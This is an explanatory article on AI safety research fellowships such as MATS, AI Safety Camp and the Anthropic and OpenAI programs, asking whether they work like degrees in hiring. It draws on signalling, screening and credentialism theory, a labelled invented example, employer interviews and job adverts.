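# AI safety fellowships as a substitute for degrees in research hiring

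## The fellowships and their place between study and a research job

AI safety fellowships are fixed-term research programs for people who want to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Fellows study how to make AI systems follow human intentions, how to protect them from theft and misuse, and how governments might regulate them. Most programs are selective and paid, and last between ten weeks and six months. Each fellow carries out a research project under a mentor, an established researcher who supervises the work and can later vouch for the fellow. Nonprofits run most of the programs, and since 2025 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have added their own.

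The usual preparation for a research post is a PhD, which takes years. If someone with only a bachelor's degree in physics completes a ten-week fellowship in autumn 2026 and then applies to an AI company's safety team, the fellowship might help her as a doctorate would have, by getting her past the first reading of her application. It might also only give the team a research project to look at. A friend of hers who was rejected from the same fellowship might be able to do the job just as well.

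*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, explains why safety researchers built this training outside universities. Until recently, most academics regarded worry about existential risk from AI as fringe, and universities could not keep pace with the field or match AI companies' computing power and model access. Government agencies had little interest in funding the work, so donors paid for it, many of them from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar.

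### The main programs

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is an independent nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London that has run since late 2021. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring channels, describes it as the largest and best known of the technical programs. In 2026 MATS added an autumn cohort and moved to three fellowships a year. The autumn fellowship lasted ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month, with free housing, meals and travel. The winter fellowship, which starts on January 19, 2027, lasts twelve weeks and pays $6,400 a month. MATS also gives its technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for compute, the processor time used to run experiments on AI models. Fellows can then apply for an extension of six to twelve months at $7,680 a month, so "MATS fellow" on a CV can mean anything from ten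 weeks of work to well over a year.

MATS divides its places into seven tracks, ranging from machine-learning experiments to biosecurity, and divides each track into streams. Each stream has its own research agenda and a mentor or team of mentors who choose its fellows. MATS compares applying to streams with applying to PhD supervisors, and the working week is also similar to a PhD student's. Fellows work forty hours a week, meet their mentor for at least one hour, and exchange messages between meetings. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan the project and deal with problems that stall it. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

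AI Safety Camp asks for far less time and offers almost no money. Participants work online in teams for three months, from January to April in the 2026 edition, on projects approved by the organizers. A project lead proposes the idea, picks the team from the applicants and guides the work, which takes the lead at least ten hours a week. The lead takes the place of a mentor and may be only a year into a PhD. The organizers had no funds for stipends when they recruited leads for the 2026 edition. A budget for the eleventh edition set stipends at $1,000 per team member and $1,500 per lead, for those who said the money would help, and AI Safety Camp described itself there as "primarily a learning-by-doing training program". It emphasizes that it reaches newcomers from places such as India, far from the field's hubs in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and from backgrounds such as law and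 hardware design. Some teams work on ways to slow or stop AI development, so a person can finish the camp with experience in campaigning but none in research.

The other two programs are lab-run fellowships, in which an AI company supplies the mentors and may later hire the fellows. Anthropic took its first fellows in March 2025. That pilot was for ten to fifteen people over six months, chiefly mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research, and Anthropic hoped each would finish with a paper as first or joint first author. The program now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part. According to Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor.

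Anthropic offered its 2026 fellows $3,850 a week, about $65,000 over the four months, while MATS fellows in the winter cohort will receive roughly $19,000 plus housing over twelve weeks. Each Anthropic fellow also has about $15,000 a month for compute. The fellows are not Anthropic employees, however. They work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces, either in shared offices or remotely. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, handles the applications. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for the program, so applicants must already be able to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. MATS does help its fellows in Berkeley with visas.

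Anthropic guarantees no fellow a job, but it looks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time role there and tells them that strong performance may indicate a good fit. This makes the four months something like a long work trial. If Anthropic hires a fellow, its staff have already watched that person work and have little need of a certificate. Other organizations have only the name of the program, the project and whatever the mentor will tell them. The program has also expanded beyond safety research. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice to the university's engineering students, lists five tracks for January 2027, including one on machine-learning systems and performance and one on economics and policy.

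The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is in its first round, a pilot that runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027, so nobody has completed it yet (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows receive a monthly stipend, compute and an OpenAI mentor, but no access to the company's internal systems. They work remotely or from Constellation's building, and OpenAI expects each to produce a substantial piece of research by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems). Other large companies have looser arrangements. *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (Campus Technology, 2026) mentions student researcher programs at Google and its DeepMind unit, and grants and residency-style programs at Microsoft and Meta, few of which concentrate on safety.

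People often start with smaller or shorter programs. SPAR pairs part-time remote mentees with mentors for three months, and ARENA runs a bootcamp of four to five weeks for engineers in London. ERA runs a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, Pivotal runs a research fellowship, and GovAI runs three-month fellowships in AI policy. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts the field into stages of readiness. It places all of these programs, along with AI Safety Camp, at the stage of a first mentored project, and MATS and the two lab-run fellowships one stage later. The post calls its sorting "somewhat vibes based", but some careers do follow this sequence. Naci Cankaya, who has a master's degree in physics, did research under one mentor at SPAR and another at MATS before going to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit.

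A fellow's placement is the job or course of study they take up after the program. Alumni profiles on the MATS home page show people using the fellowship as a way into a doctorate, alongside a first degree, and with no degree in view. Johannes Treutlein went from MATS in 2022 into a PhD at Berkeley, and from 2024 worked at Anthropic. Cody Rushing was an undergraduate when he continued his MATS research with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who writes that he had no academic background, later tested GPT-4 before its release as a contractor and then founded a company. MATS chose these people to advertise the program, so their profiles don't show what the typical fellow does.

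According to Larkin, MATS now also offers a residency above the fellowship level for researchers with their own agenda, lasting six to 24 months with a salary of $155,000 to $285,000 a year. The nearest university equivalent would be a postdoctoral post, which normally requires a PhD that a resident may not have.

### How a fellowship differs from a degree

An accrediting agency or a government provides some oversight of what universities teach and how they examine students, but no such body oversees the fellowships. Some MATS mentors work at the University of California, Berkeley, but MATS is independent of the university and its fellows do not get student cards. The fellowships test applicants before entry and have no final examination, so a fellow who is still working in the last week has, for most purposes, completed the program. The closest thing to a grade at MATS is an extension, which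 goes to fellows who have shown strong research potential. An employer who knows only that someone completed a fellowship cannot tell how well they did.

The programs also share no common standard, and their total hours vary widely. Ten weeks at MATS come to roughly 400 hours, and four months as an Anthropic fellow to nearly 700. An AI Safety Camp lead who works the minimum puts in about 130. SPAR accepts projects that need between five and twenty hours a week from each mentee, so a mentee may put in as few as 65 hours in total. Degrees vary in quality too, but a bachelor's degree has a more or less agreed length, and a reader who doesn't know the university can still guess roughly what the holder studied, which the term "AI safety fellowship" doesn't allow.

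Fellows have a mentor who can vouch for them in place of a degree. MATS generally lists each alumnus's mentor alongside their cohort. Joseph Bloom, now head of model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, is listed as a fellow mentored by Neel Nanda, and several others as former fellows of Evan Hubinger, who is now at Anthropic. Because the field is small, many of the people who hire know these mentors and can ask them about a candidate. A PhD supervisor can also vouch for a student, but the student has a degree as well, which still counts with employers who have never heard of the supervisor.

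A fellow also leaves with a research project. Doctoral students take courses and examinations as well as writing a thesis, while fellows attend workshops and seminars without earning course credits and depend almost entirely on one piece of research. If it leads to a public paper, later employers can read it. Alex Cloud and Minh Le, for instance, worked as Anthropic fellows on subliminal learning, the finding that one model can pass a trait to another through training data with no visible connection to the trait. Such a paper is better evidence of research ability than a course grade, but it leaves unclear how much of the idea was the fellow's own, since Anthropic's mentors bring the ideas and a MATS stream starts from its mentor's agenda. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Pranjal Garg, an applicant who read the public project lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal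 and AI Safety Camp, describes the projects as "more like a bet than a menu", meaning that they show what senior researchers think is worth trying now. A fellow learns the part of the field that the mentor has chosen to pursue, and may learn little of the rest.

The university route is slower, but Transformer points out that peer review, credentialing and years of training earn scientists a good deal of public trust, some of which safety researchers gave up when they built their own institutions. The loss may hardly matter inside the field, where a hiring manager at a safety organization probably knows what MATS is, but a government department or a university appointments committee may not.

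A credential is a mark of past achievement, such as a degree, that employers use to judge people they have not worked with. Whether completing a fellowship has become a credential depends on how employers treat it, but the programs themselves already treat it as one when they recruit supervisors. AI Safety Camp requires research experience of anyone who wants to lead a research project, and applicants qualify if they are at least one year into a PhD or have completed a safety research program such as MATS or an earlier camp. SPAR seems to give fellowships more weight. It looks for mentors whose research experience matches that of "a late PhD student or a MATS scholar", apparently treating twelve weeks in MATS as comparable to several years of a PhD.

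SPAR's detailed rules are less generous. Senior graduate students may propose any project within its areas, while MATS scholars, like junior graduate students, must stay close to their existing research. Applicants in neither group need "legible credentials" for the project they propose. These rules cover a part-time role of two to ten hours a week for a few months, where a poor choice does much less harm than a poor hire.

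## Theory: what a certificate can tell an employer, and how it can exclude

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because an employer discovers how productive someone is only after they have spent time in the job. Until then, an employer hiring a researcher has to rely on schooling, past work and references. Economists and sociologists have four main explanations of why a credential helps in hiring. The program may have taught the holder something useful. The holder may have earned the credential to prove an ability she already had. The institution may have picked out able people. Or people who already hold good jobs may be using the credential to keep those jobs for others like themselves. More than one of these can be true of the same fellowship.

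### Teaching, signalling and screening

Economists call the skills that make a worker more productive human capital. On this account, a fellow gets a post on a safety team because ten weeks of supervised research made her a better researcher. The skills need not be technical. In a 1973 paper excerpted in Econlib's *What Arrow Said* (2012), the economist Kenneth Arrow included punctuality, getting along with others and carrying out assigned tasks. For a fellow, the equivalents might be abandoning an unpromising experiment or writing up a result so that others can check it. If a fellowship's only value were the skills it taught, an employer who could test for them would learn nothing more from the certificate and would be just as willing to hire someone who had learned them alone.

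In Spence's main example, education teaches nothing. Half of all workers produce 1 unit of value, half produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Education is harder for the less productive workers, so y units of it cost them y but cost the others only y/2. Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education is a high producer, and pay such people 2 and everyone else 1. A low producer who got the education would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 she earns without it, so she doesn't get it. A high producer keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she does. Employers then find that their belief was correct, although nobody has learned anything useful. Any requirement between 1 and 2 has the same result, but a higher one within that range costs the high producers more.

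The signal can leave even the high producers worse off. Without it, employers in this example would pay everyone the average of 1.5, which is more than high producers keep after paying for their education. If only one worker in ten were a high producer, the average wage would be 1.1, and high producers would gain from the signal. Able people therefore have the most reason to want a credential when they are rare among the applicants.

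Spence's central condition is that the signal must be easier to get for people who are better at the job. Most fellowships pay their fellows, so the burden is the time spent on applications and tests and any income the fellow gives up. Better researchers probably find the tests easier, but some obstacles have nothing to do with research ability. Anthropic's rule against sponsoring visas shuts out some talented researchers, and AI Safety Camp, which may pay no stipend, is easier to join for people with savings. Where getting a fellowship depends on wealth or nationality, employers learn about those rather than about research ability.

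Spence also found that a credential can remain a job requirement after it has stopped being informative. If employers assume that everyone without it is less productive, and it is easy enough to get, everybody gets it. Spence called such credentials "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". If every applicant to a safety team had done a fellowship, it would no longer help the team choose between them, but applicants would still feel they had to do one.

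In Spence's model, anyone willing to bear the cost can get the credential. Arrow's account fits fellowships better because they choose their fellows. He described higher education as a screening device that "sorts out individuals of differing abilities" and so gives employers information. He also accepted that professional schools and science courses teach real skills, and said he had made his model one-sided to develop it.

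Arrow's college filters people at admission and again when it passes or fails them. Burdett (1976), in *The Testing and Sorting Functions of Higher Education*, pointed out that such a filter need not produce any new information. Arrow's college admits the students with the best school records, and their chance of graduating depends only on those records. Its graduates are a little better on average than its entrants, but an employer who could see the school records would learn nothing more from the degree. Burdett called this sorting, as distinct from testing, which reveals something nobody knew before. For example, if two students have identical school records but one is much more productive, an exam that only the better one can pass tells them apart.

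A fellowship that chose people by their CVs would only sort them, which an employer could do by reading the same CVs. Work samples and interviews add some new information, and a mentor who watches a fellow work on a research problem for ten weeks learns much more. Burdett argues that even sorting can be worth paying for if the information is expensive to collect, or if only the institution knows which records predict good work. Both conditions seem plausible here. A safety nonprofit with eight staff can't read two thousand applications for one vacancy, and mentors may be better than a recruiter at spotting a promising research proposal.

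How much an employer learns from a mentor depends on who the mentor is. Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, studied 6,320 applications to a leading economics PhD program. Referees' ratings and letters counted for more in admissions than scores on the standard entrance exam. Referees who wrote for several applicants had more influence than those who wrote for only one, and deserved it, because they were less inclined to give everyone top marks. However, they were limited in number and tended to be more prominent economists. A MATS mentor who recommends fellows year after year is in a similar position, and risks their reputation by overpraising one. The ratings in the study were still noisy, with referees often disagreeing about the same applicant. Those applicants had at least three references, whereas a fellow may have only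 one mentor who knows their work well.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 2,200 people apply to a fellowship and that 220 of them would be strong hires for a safety organization. The program has 120 places, and its selectors admit strong applicants at five times the rate of the others. They therefore take about 19% of the strong applicants and 4% of the rest, which gives 43 strong fellows and 77 others. An employer who picked an applicant at random would have a 10% chance of a strong hire, compared with 36% if she picked a fellow at random.

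At the end, the mentors endorse 80% of the strong fellows and 30% of the rest. That makes about 57 endorsed fellows, of whom 34 are strong, so an endorsement raises the chance that a fellow is strong to about 60%. Of the 63 fellows without an endorsement, only about nine are strong. Their chance is 14%, hardly better than a random applicant's, although their CVs list the same fellowship.

| Whom the employer picks | Number of people | Strong hires among them | Chance of a strong hire |
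|---|---|---|---|
| Any applicant | 2,200 | 220 | 10% |
| Any fellow | 120 | 43 | 36% |
| A fellow with the mentor's endorsement | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| A fellow without it | 63 | 9 | 14% |
| A rejected applicant | 2,080 | 177 | 8.5% |

On average, the employer would have to interview ten random applicants to meet one strong candidate, but only about three fellows, or fewer than two endorsed fellows. If each interview takes a researcher's afternoon, she should start with the endorsed fellows. That choice will be right on average, and she can make it without being prejudiced against anyone else.

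Yet the program turned away about 177 of the 220 strong applicants, or four in five. Much of this is due to the limited number of places, since even perfect selectors would have had to reject 100 of them. Rejection is also very weak evidence about a person, lowering the chance that they are strong only from 10% to 8.5%, whereas admission more than triples it. Employers therefore have good reason to count a fellowship in a candidate's favor, but it is mostly a mistake to count the lack of one against them.

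She could look for the 177 strong applicants the program missed herself. If she gave all 2,080 rejected applicants a work test as accurate as the mentors' judgment, about 142 strong people would pass, more than three times as many as the program admitted. But about 571 others would pass too, so only one in five who passed would be strong, and she would have 2,080 tests to mark. No employer with two vacancies would do that. So every employer can make a sensible decision while the field as a whole misses most of the able people who want to work in it.

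In Spence's model, employers correct their beliefs by watching how the people they hire perform. If they hire only people with the credential, they never see how people without it perform, so they can go on underrating them indefinitely.

The 77 weaker fellows benefit from this, because an employer who knows nothing else about them gives each the group's 36% chance. Something similar may happen with elite colleges. Among the applicants Bai and colleagues studied, graduates of the Ivy League and a few comparable universities were twice as likely as others to get into a top-ten PhD program. This preference may be fair, since those graduates also did better in the academic job market, but a student may still gain simply because employers group her with able people.

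Suppose the invented program, which so far has taught nobody anything, also turned a quarter of its 77 weaker fellows into strong researchers. Then 62 of the 120 would be strong by the end, or 52%. An employer would see only that fellows tend to do well. She couldn't say how much of this was a selection effect (the program admitted people who would have done well anyway) and how much was a training effect (it taught them something). Barnard, Cowan and Müller (2016), in *On the value of foreign PhDs in the developing world*, tried to separate the two for academics in South Africa who had earned their PhDs at home or abroad, and found that selection contributed nearly as much to their careers as training did. The employer may not care about the difference, since she gets a good researcher either way. It matters much more to a donor deciding whether to pay for another cohort, and to a rejected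 applicant wondering what she has missed.

### Social closure

In the example, nobody intended the exclusion. Sociologists have a less innocent explanation, social closure, in which a group protects its advantages by keeping other people out. In *Functional and Conflict Theories of Educational Stratification*, Collins (1971) contrasted two explanations for why employers had come to demand more schooling. One was that technology had made jobs harder. The other was that status groups, meaning people who share a culture and social standing, were competing to control jobs by imposing their own cultural standards on hiring.

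He developed the second idea in *The Credential Society* (Collins, 1979). People learn most job skills at work, he argued, and schooling requirements mainly keep them out of the jobs where they would learn. Secretaries were well placed to learn management, for instance, but almost none moved up into their boss's job. Collins blamed the barrier between men's and women's work, and expected rising credential requirements for managers to make the move even harder. As more people obtain a credential, it gives its holders less of an advantage, so employers ask for a higher one and everyone spends longer in school for the same jobs. Collins also saw private credentials spreading into trades where school certificates had never mattered. Big car companies and chain stores were starting to reserve repair jobs for graduates of their own training programs, which shut out mechanics who had learned by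 experience. A lab-run fellowship that became the usual way into an AI company's safety team would be a close parallel.

The standards a group imposes may not look social. An applicant to a safety fellowship may do better if she knows the field's vocabulary, has read the same essays as the selectors and shares their sense of which risks are serious. Some of this knowledge is useful in the job, because a researcher has to know what others have tried, but some of it may only mark her as one of the group. An outsider who is rejected for lacking it will probably call the result gatekeeping, the use of a credential to exclude people who could do the work without it. The selectors may sincerely believe they were judging competence.

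Collins wanted to make formal credential requirements for jobs illegal and replace them with apprenticeship. Under his plan, future doctors would all start as hospital orderlies, leave for about two years of medical school and then return to train on the wards. A short fellowship spent on real research beside an experienced researcher, with no degree required, is close to what he recommended. If employers began to require the fellowship, it would become the kind of credential requirement he objected to.

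There are reasons to doubt that closure has gone that far in AI safety. Collins was writing about American mass schooling, with its compulsory attendance and licensed professions, whereas no law or professional body controls who may do AI safety research. An organization that is short of good people also hurts itself by turning them away for lack of a certificate. But closure can also work through personal connections, and in a field this small many of the people who hire already know the mentors.

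The value of a new credential also depends on who reads it. In *Educational Entrepreneurship in a Changing America*, his foreword to a later edition of Collins's book, Stevens observes that the legal status and exchange value of online course certificates and digital badges are not yet settled. Much the same is true of the fellowships, whose names count for less outside the field than inside it.

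### Finishing and attending

Economists have tried for decades to measure how much of the reward for education comes from learning and how much from the certificate. One approach is to compare people who spent equally long in education, only some of whom finished. A student who drops out a month before the end of a four-year degree has learned nearly everything a graduate has, so if graduates still earn much more, the certificate itself appears to be worth something. This extra pay is called the sheepskin effect, because diplomas were once made of sheepskin.

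*Ability Bias, Diploma Signaling, or Human Capital?* (Kejriwal, Li and Totty, 2025) used many years of wage records for 1,176 Americans to adjust for lasting differences in ability. In its preferred estimate, 47% of the apparent return to schooling came from abilities people already had, 39% from holding a degree and 14% from what they had learned. A college degree raised wages by 14% to 17% among people with the same years of schooling, but a high school diploma added almost nothing.

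Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, compared people who barely passed their school's exit exam with people who barely failed it. The two groups should be almost identical except that one of them got the diploma. Martorell and Clark (2010), an earlier report with the same title, used records from Florida and Texas and found that the diploma had little effect on earnings, ruling out a gain of more than 5% or 6%.

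Other methods produce much higher estimates of learning's share of the return to schooling. Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, used changes in Norway's compulsory schooling laws and attributed 70% of the return to higher productivity and 30% to signalling. Huntington-Klein (2018), in *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable*, doubts that more data will ever settle the split, partly because a diploma can certify skills that students learned on the course. He simulated students who start with the same ability and learn different amounts each year, with the college failing the weakest tenth each year. The final year brought a return of 115%, against about 30% for each of the previous two. Differences in learning caused this entire jump in the simulation, though it looks like a huge sheepskin effect.

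He also discusses what economists call the foot-in-the-door effect, which makes fellowships especially hard to judge. Suppose an AI company hires a fellow instead of an equally able applicant whom the fellowship rejected. After two years of working on the company's models with its researchers, the fellow will probably be the better researcher. Anyone who compared the two then would conclude that the program had chosen well, even though its choice had created the difference by helping the fellow get the job.

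Fellowships have no final exam, and they also lack the dropouts and failures that a sheepskin study needs. At MATS, the closest comparison would be between fellows who won an extension and those who did not, but the first group was more promising from the start. Comparing applicants who only just got into a program with those who only just missed would be fairer. It would measure the combined effect of everything the fellowship provides, including the teaching, the name and the mentor's recommendation, but not the effect of each.

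### Five tests

A fellowship might work like a degree in one respect and not in another. Degrees themselves vary, as the difference between the high school diploma and the college degree suggests. Five tests cover the main possibilities:

- Substitution: the fellowship opens jobs to people without advanced degrees. If employers mostly hire fellows who also have a PhD, it is an addition to the degree and doesn't replace it.
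- Portability: it counts with employers that did not run it. A company that hires its own fellows already knows their work, so those hires say little about what the certificate is worth elsewhere.
- Completion: finishing adds something beyond admission. If an employer would be just as impressed by the offer letter, only the program's selection is doing any work.
- Validity: the people the program selects go on to do better work than those it turns away. A fair comparison has to allow for the head start that selection gives them.
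- Exclusion: lacking the fellowship hurts people who are equally able. This is the hardest to observe, because the people it concerns are the ones employers never hired.

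## What employers say they look for

Several of these tests depend on what employers want, which they describe in interviews and job adverts. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they needed and their hiring difficulties. Most were team leads, program leads or founders. They worked at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funding bodies and government organizations. MATS chose these organizations from its own knowledge of the field.

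John Teichman conducted every interview, analyzed the results and wrote the report. MATS presents it as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and readers seldom learn how many of the 23 interviewees held a particular view. Teichman also spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research, so the findings about policy jobs are weaker.

MATS also has a stake in the answer. It runs one of the programs, concludes that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring, and ends its report with an appeal for donations. Interviewees may have been polite about fellowships because a fellowship program was interviewing them. They still made several discouraging comments, which are probably the most trustworthy part of the report because MATS had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

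### Why a reference outweighs a certificate

Drawing on the interviews, MATS traces employers' preferences to a shortage of supervisors. Many able junior researchers are entering the field, and some organizations have the money to hire them. But each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organization that grows too fast overloads its senior staff. Organizations therefore hire people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and be useful immediately.

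Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, described the same shortage in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from around the start of 2026. (MATS sponsors the podcast, and its host donates to MATS.) Kidd said that managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people each, and he believed that one manager on Anthropic's Alignment Science team had 18. With teams this flat, a new hire has to be worth the extra management and soon be able to manage others. Hiring managers told MATS that they had the money and a clear need, but that applicants did not meet their bar.

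A bad hire uses up supervision that the organization can't spare, so employers want strong evidence before they commit. The interviewees preferred to have worked with the person themselves, or to have a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgment they trusted. They learned far more from either than from credentials, interviews or even publications. A colleague's opinion can be more useful than a paper because a paper usually has several authors, and the mentor knows which of them had the idea and which got stuck.

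Employers also need to be able to judge how far to trust a referee's praise. Interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic recommendations because "every professor says their students are brilliant". When a mentor has sent fellows to the same few teams for years, those teams can compare the mentor's praise with the fellows themselves. The economics admissions committee in the previous section seems to have reasoned the same way when it gave more weight to referees who wrote for several applicants.

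Fellowships let an established researcher watch a newcomer at work for a few months before anyone has to offer a job. They also give the newcomer time to learn to work faster, write more clearly and develop what the field calls research taste, the ability to tell which projects are worth doing.

If MATS is right about this, employers value a fellowship mainly for the people a fellow meets there. Two fellows from the same cohort could then have very different prospects, depending on what their mentors tell a hiring manager. The fellowship would also help only with employers who know the mentor's reputation.

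Kidd gave the name itself a little more weight. He said MATS tries to give fellows credibility, though not formal accreditation, through the mentor's reference, the demanding selection process and a published piece of research. Passing selection is itself a credential, and a fellow has it from the day of the offer. But Kidd said that finishing MATS without a strong piece of work, while great to have on a résumé, in many cases won't be enough. He also thought many people should stay in academia and get a bachelor's degree and a PhD. Kidd heads a fellowship, so his view is fairly good evidence that the field doesn't treat the two routes as interchangeable.

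A shortage of supervisors doesn't limit hiring everywhere. Some larger, well-established organizations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits stopped them, and even an excellent reference can't get a fellow hired when there is no open post.

### Limits of a fellowship's value

Interviewees told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to separate independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. This is a serious weakness, because employers short of supervisors care about independence more than almost anything else. It may also be hard to fix within the usual format, because a mentor who has helped a fellow every week can't easily tell how the fellow would have managed alone. A MATS extension presumably gives a better idea.

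Other interviewees suggested shorter, four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. These employers would give up most of what a fellowship teaches to see more people, which suggests that they value fellowships chiefly as a screening device, much as Arrow described college. They also wanted to know who could work well in their own organization, so passing such a trial might mean little to anyone else.

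At the largest AI companies, researchers test new safety ideas, and a separate group of engineers builds them into products. Most fellows cannot get the engineering jobs, however good they are. The engineers have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Nobody can practice this outside the companies, and it takes software skills that people typically build over years in industry, so the companies fill these jobs largely from their existing engineering staff. They will consider outsiders for safety research, especially those with a specialty such as evaluating language models.

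Governance employers found that many technically strong candidates lacked experience of government and didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Interviewees thought people learn much of this only by working in government, and they valued time in a congressional office or an agency far more than a policy project done in isolation.

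Employers also expected that, because of AI, within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out other people's technical plans and more people with research taste, strategic judgment and skill in directing AI systems. Some teams at the leading companies said the way they worked had "completely changed" in three years, as AI agents took over building entire features. Experienced engineers notice and fix badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later.

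For MATS's previous study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (May 2024), yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews lasting 30 minutes to two hours. They sorted researchers into Iterators, who run experiments quickly on an existing agenda; Connectors, who turn theory into new agendas; and Amplifiers, who manage people and projects. Most organizations wanted Iterators, and few wanted Connectors. In late 2025 employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over running experiments day to day.

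The change could lead employers to give less weight to a fellowship's name and more to a mentor's opinion. In 2024 yams and colleagues thought an employer could spot a good Iterator from the number of papers on a CV or the speed of a coding test, while a Connector's promise usually showed only after weeks of conversation with several experts. An employer who selects mainly by coding tests would learn little about that promise.

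MATS said that the skills take years to develop and that its main program lasted only ten weeks at the time, so "identification does a lot of the heavy lifting". It preferred applicants who were already 90 percent of the way there. By its own account, then, much of what employers saw in its fellows came from selection.

Neither set of interviews is a reliable forecast. An Anthropic interpretability researcher commented that the 2024 report underemphasized research engineers, and that the most important vacancies on their own team were for managers. When a reader later asked how the 2024 findings had held up, someone replied for MATS that nobody had formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound.

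### Entry requirements for lab-run programs

The lab-run fellowships require few formal credentials. Anthropic tells applicants to its main fellowship that it cares "much more about your ability to execute on research than your credentials". They don't need a PhD, published papers or previous experience in machine learning, but they do need a strong technical background and fluency in Python. OpenAI puts research ability, technical judgment and execution above specific credentials, and welcomes people from social science and privacy research as well as computer science.

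Both companies want references, however. Anthropic planned to check them at the first stage for its 2026 cohorts, together with the application form, and OpenAI requires applicants to supply reference contacts. A self-taught programmer who has never worked for anyone known in the field does not need a degree, but she does need someone to vouch for her. She might get a reference by first doing a smaller program such as SPAR.

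Anthropic sets stricter entry requirements in two newer programs. One is the *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* program, a four-month fellowship that starts in January 2027. Applicants must have or be finishing a PhD in one of five fields, including philosophy, economics and law, or have done comparable research. Fellows test and improve the company's Claude models on questions in their own field, such as hard cases in ethics. They earn $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months, well above the main program's stipend.

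The difference probably arises because Anthropic's researchers can judge a machine-learning experiment themselves, whoever ran it, but few of them could judge a paper in legal theory. It makes sense to rely first on a university's verdict there, though applicants still do a take-home exercise and discuss their research with Anthropic staff later on. If this explanation is right, a fellowship might replace a degree for machine-learning safety work, but not for work in economics or law.

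The Anthropic Residency, which took applications until November 22, 2026, is for people who are already well established: professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a senior grade at technology companies). It pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for placements of six weeks to six months, and requires no background in machine learning. Anthropic's reason is that the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing increasingly matters most in AI research. That matches what MATS heard in its interviews a year earlier. It is discouraging for recent graduates, because Anthropic is looking for that judgment in people who gained it by leading work elsewhere.

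### Entry requirements for jobs

In a London advert for research engineers on its Alignment Science team, Anthropic lists "formal certifications or education credentials" among the things candidates don't need. Further down, it requires a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. That requirement looks like standard text that appears on all the company's adverts. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had reworded it to allow an equivalent combination of education, training and experience. A fellowship could reasonably count as training, though Anthropic doesn't mention fellowships.

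In the same London advert, Anthropic looks for some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety research, and a good fellowship gives people both. Anthropic also wants significant experience in software, machine-learning or research engineering, which few people could get in three months.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, mentions fellowships in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert for its Model Transparency team that closed in June 2026. Joseph Bloom, who leads the team, is a former MATS fellow. For research scientists, but not research engineers, the advert lists previous training in technical AI safety, "such as through the MATS program or similar", as one of several useful signals. UK AISI doesn't expect candidates to have all of them. Candidates for both roles must have a record of relevant,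 high-quality work, which can consist of blog posts.

UK AISI's *Control Red Team* advert, which has a September 2026 deadline, comes closest to ranking a fellowship above a degree. UK AISI lists as highly desirable "participation in an AI safety research or fellowship programme", or comparable proof that the applicant can produce research independently. It says it is less interested in credentials as such. A computer science degree or a first-author conference paper is welcome, but neither is necessary and neither makes up for lacking the signals on the list.

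UK AISI asks about participation in a fellowship and doesn't mention finishing one, so its advert doesn't support the idea that completion adds anything to admission. It accepts other evidence of independent research equally, so an applicant without a fellowship should be at no disadvantage on paper. But the same list includes existing relationships with researchers who work on AI control (ways of keeping an untrustworthy model from doing harm), which people who have been through a fellowship are far more likely to have.

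The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, says in its *Research Engineer* advert that it is looking for a current PhD student or researcher with at least one paper at a top machine-learning conference. Exceptional candidates with a strong publication record can apply whatever their degree, so papers can substitute for a PhD. A fellowship would help such an applicant mainly by leading to a conference paper, and a workshop paper would help less. Redwood Research asks for communication skills, an interest in AI safety and, for technical jobs, experience with machine learning and software. It does not mention a degree, and it refers people who want a fellowship to MATS or to the Astra Fellowship at Constellation.

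None of these employers seems to require a fellowship or to state explicitly that one can replace a degree. They accept experience, publications or other visible work instead of a degree, and a fellowship can provide some of each.

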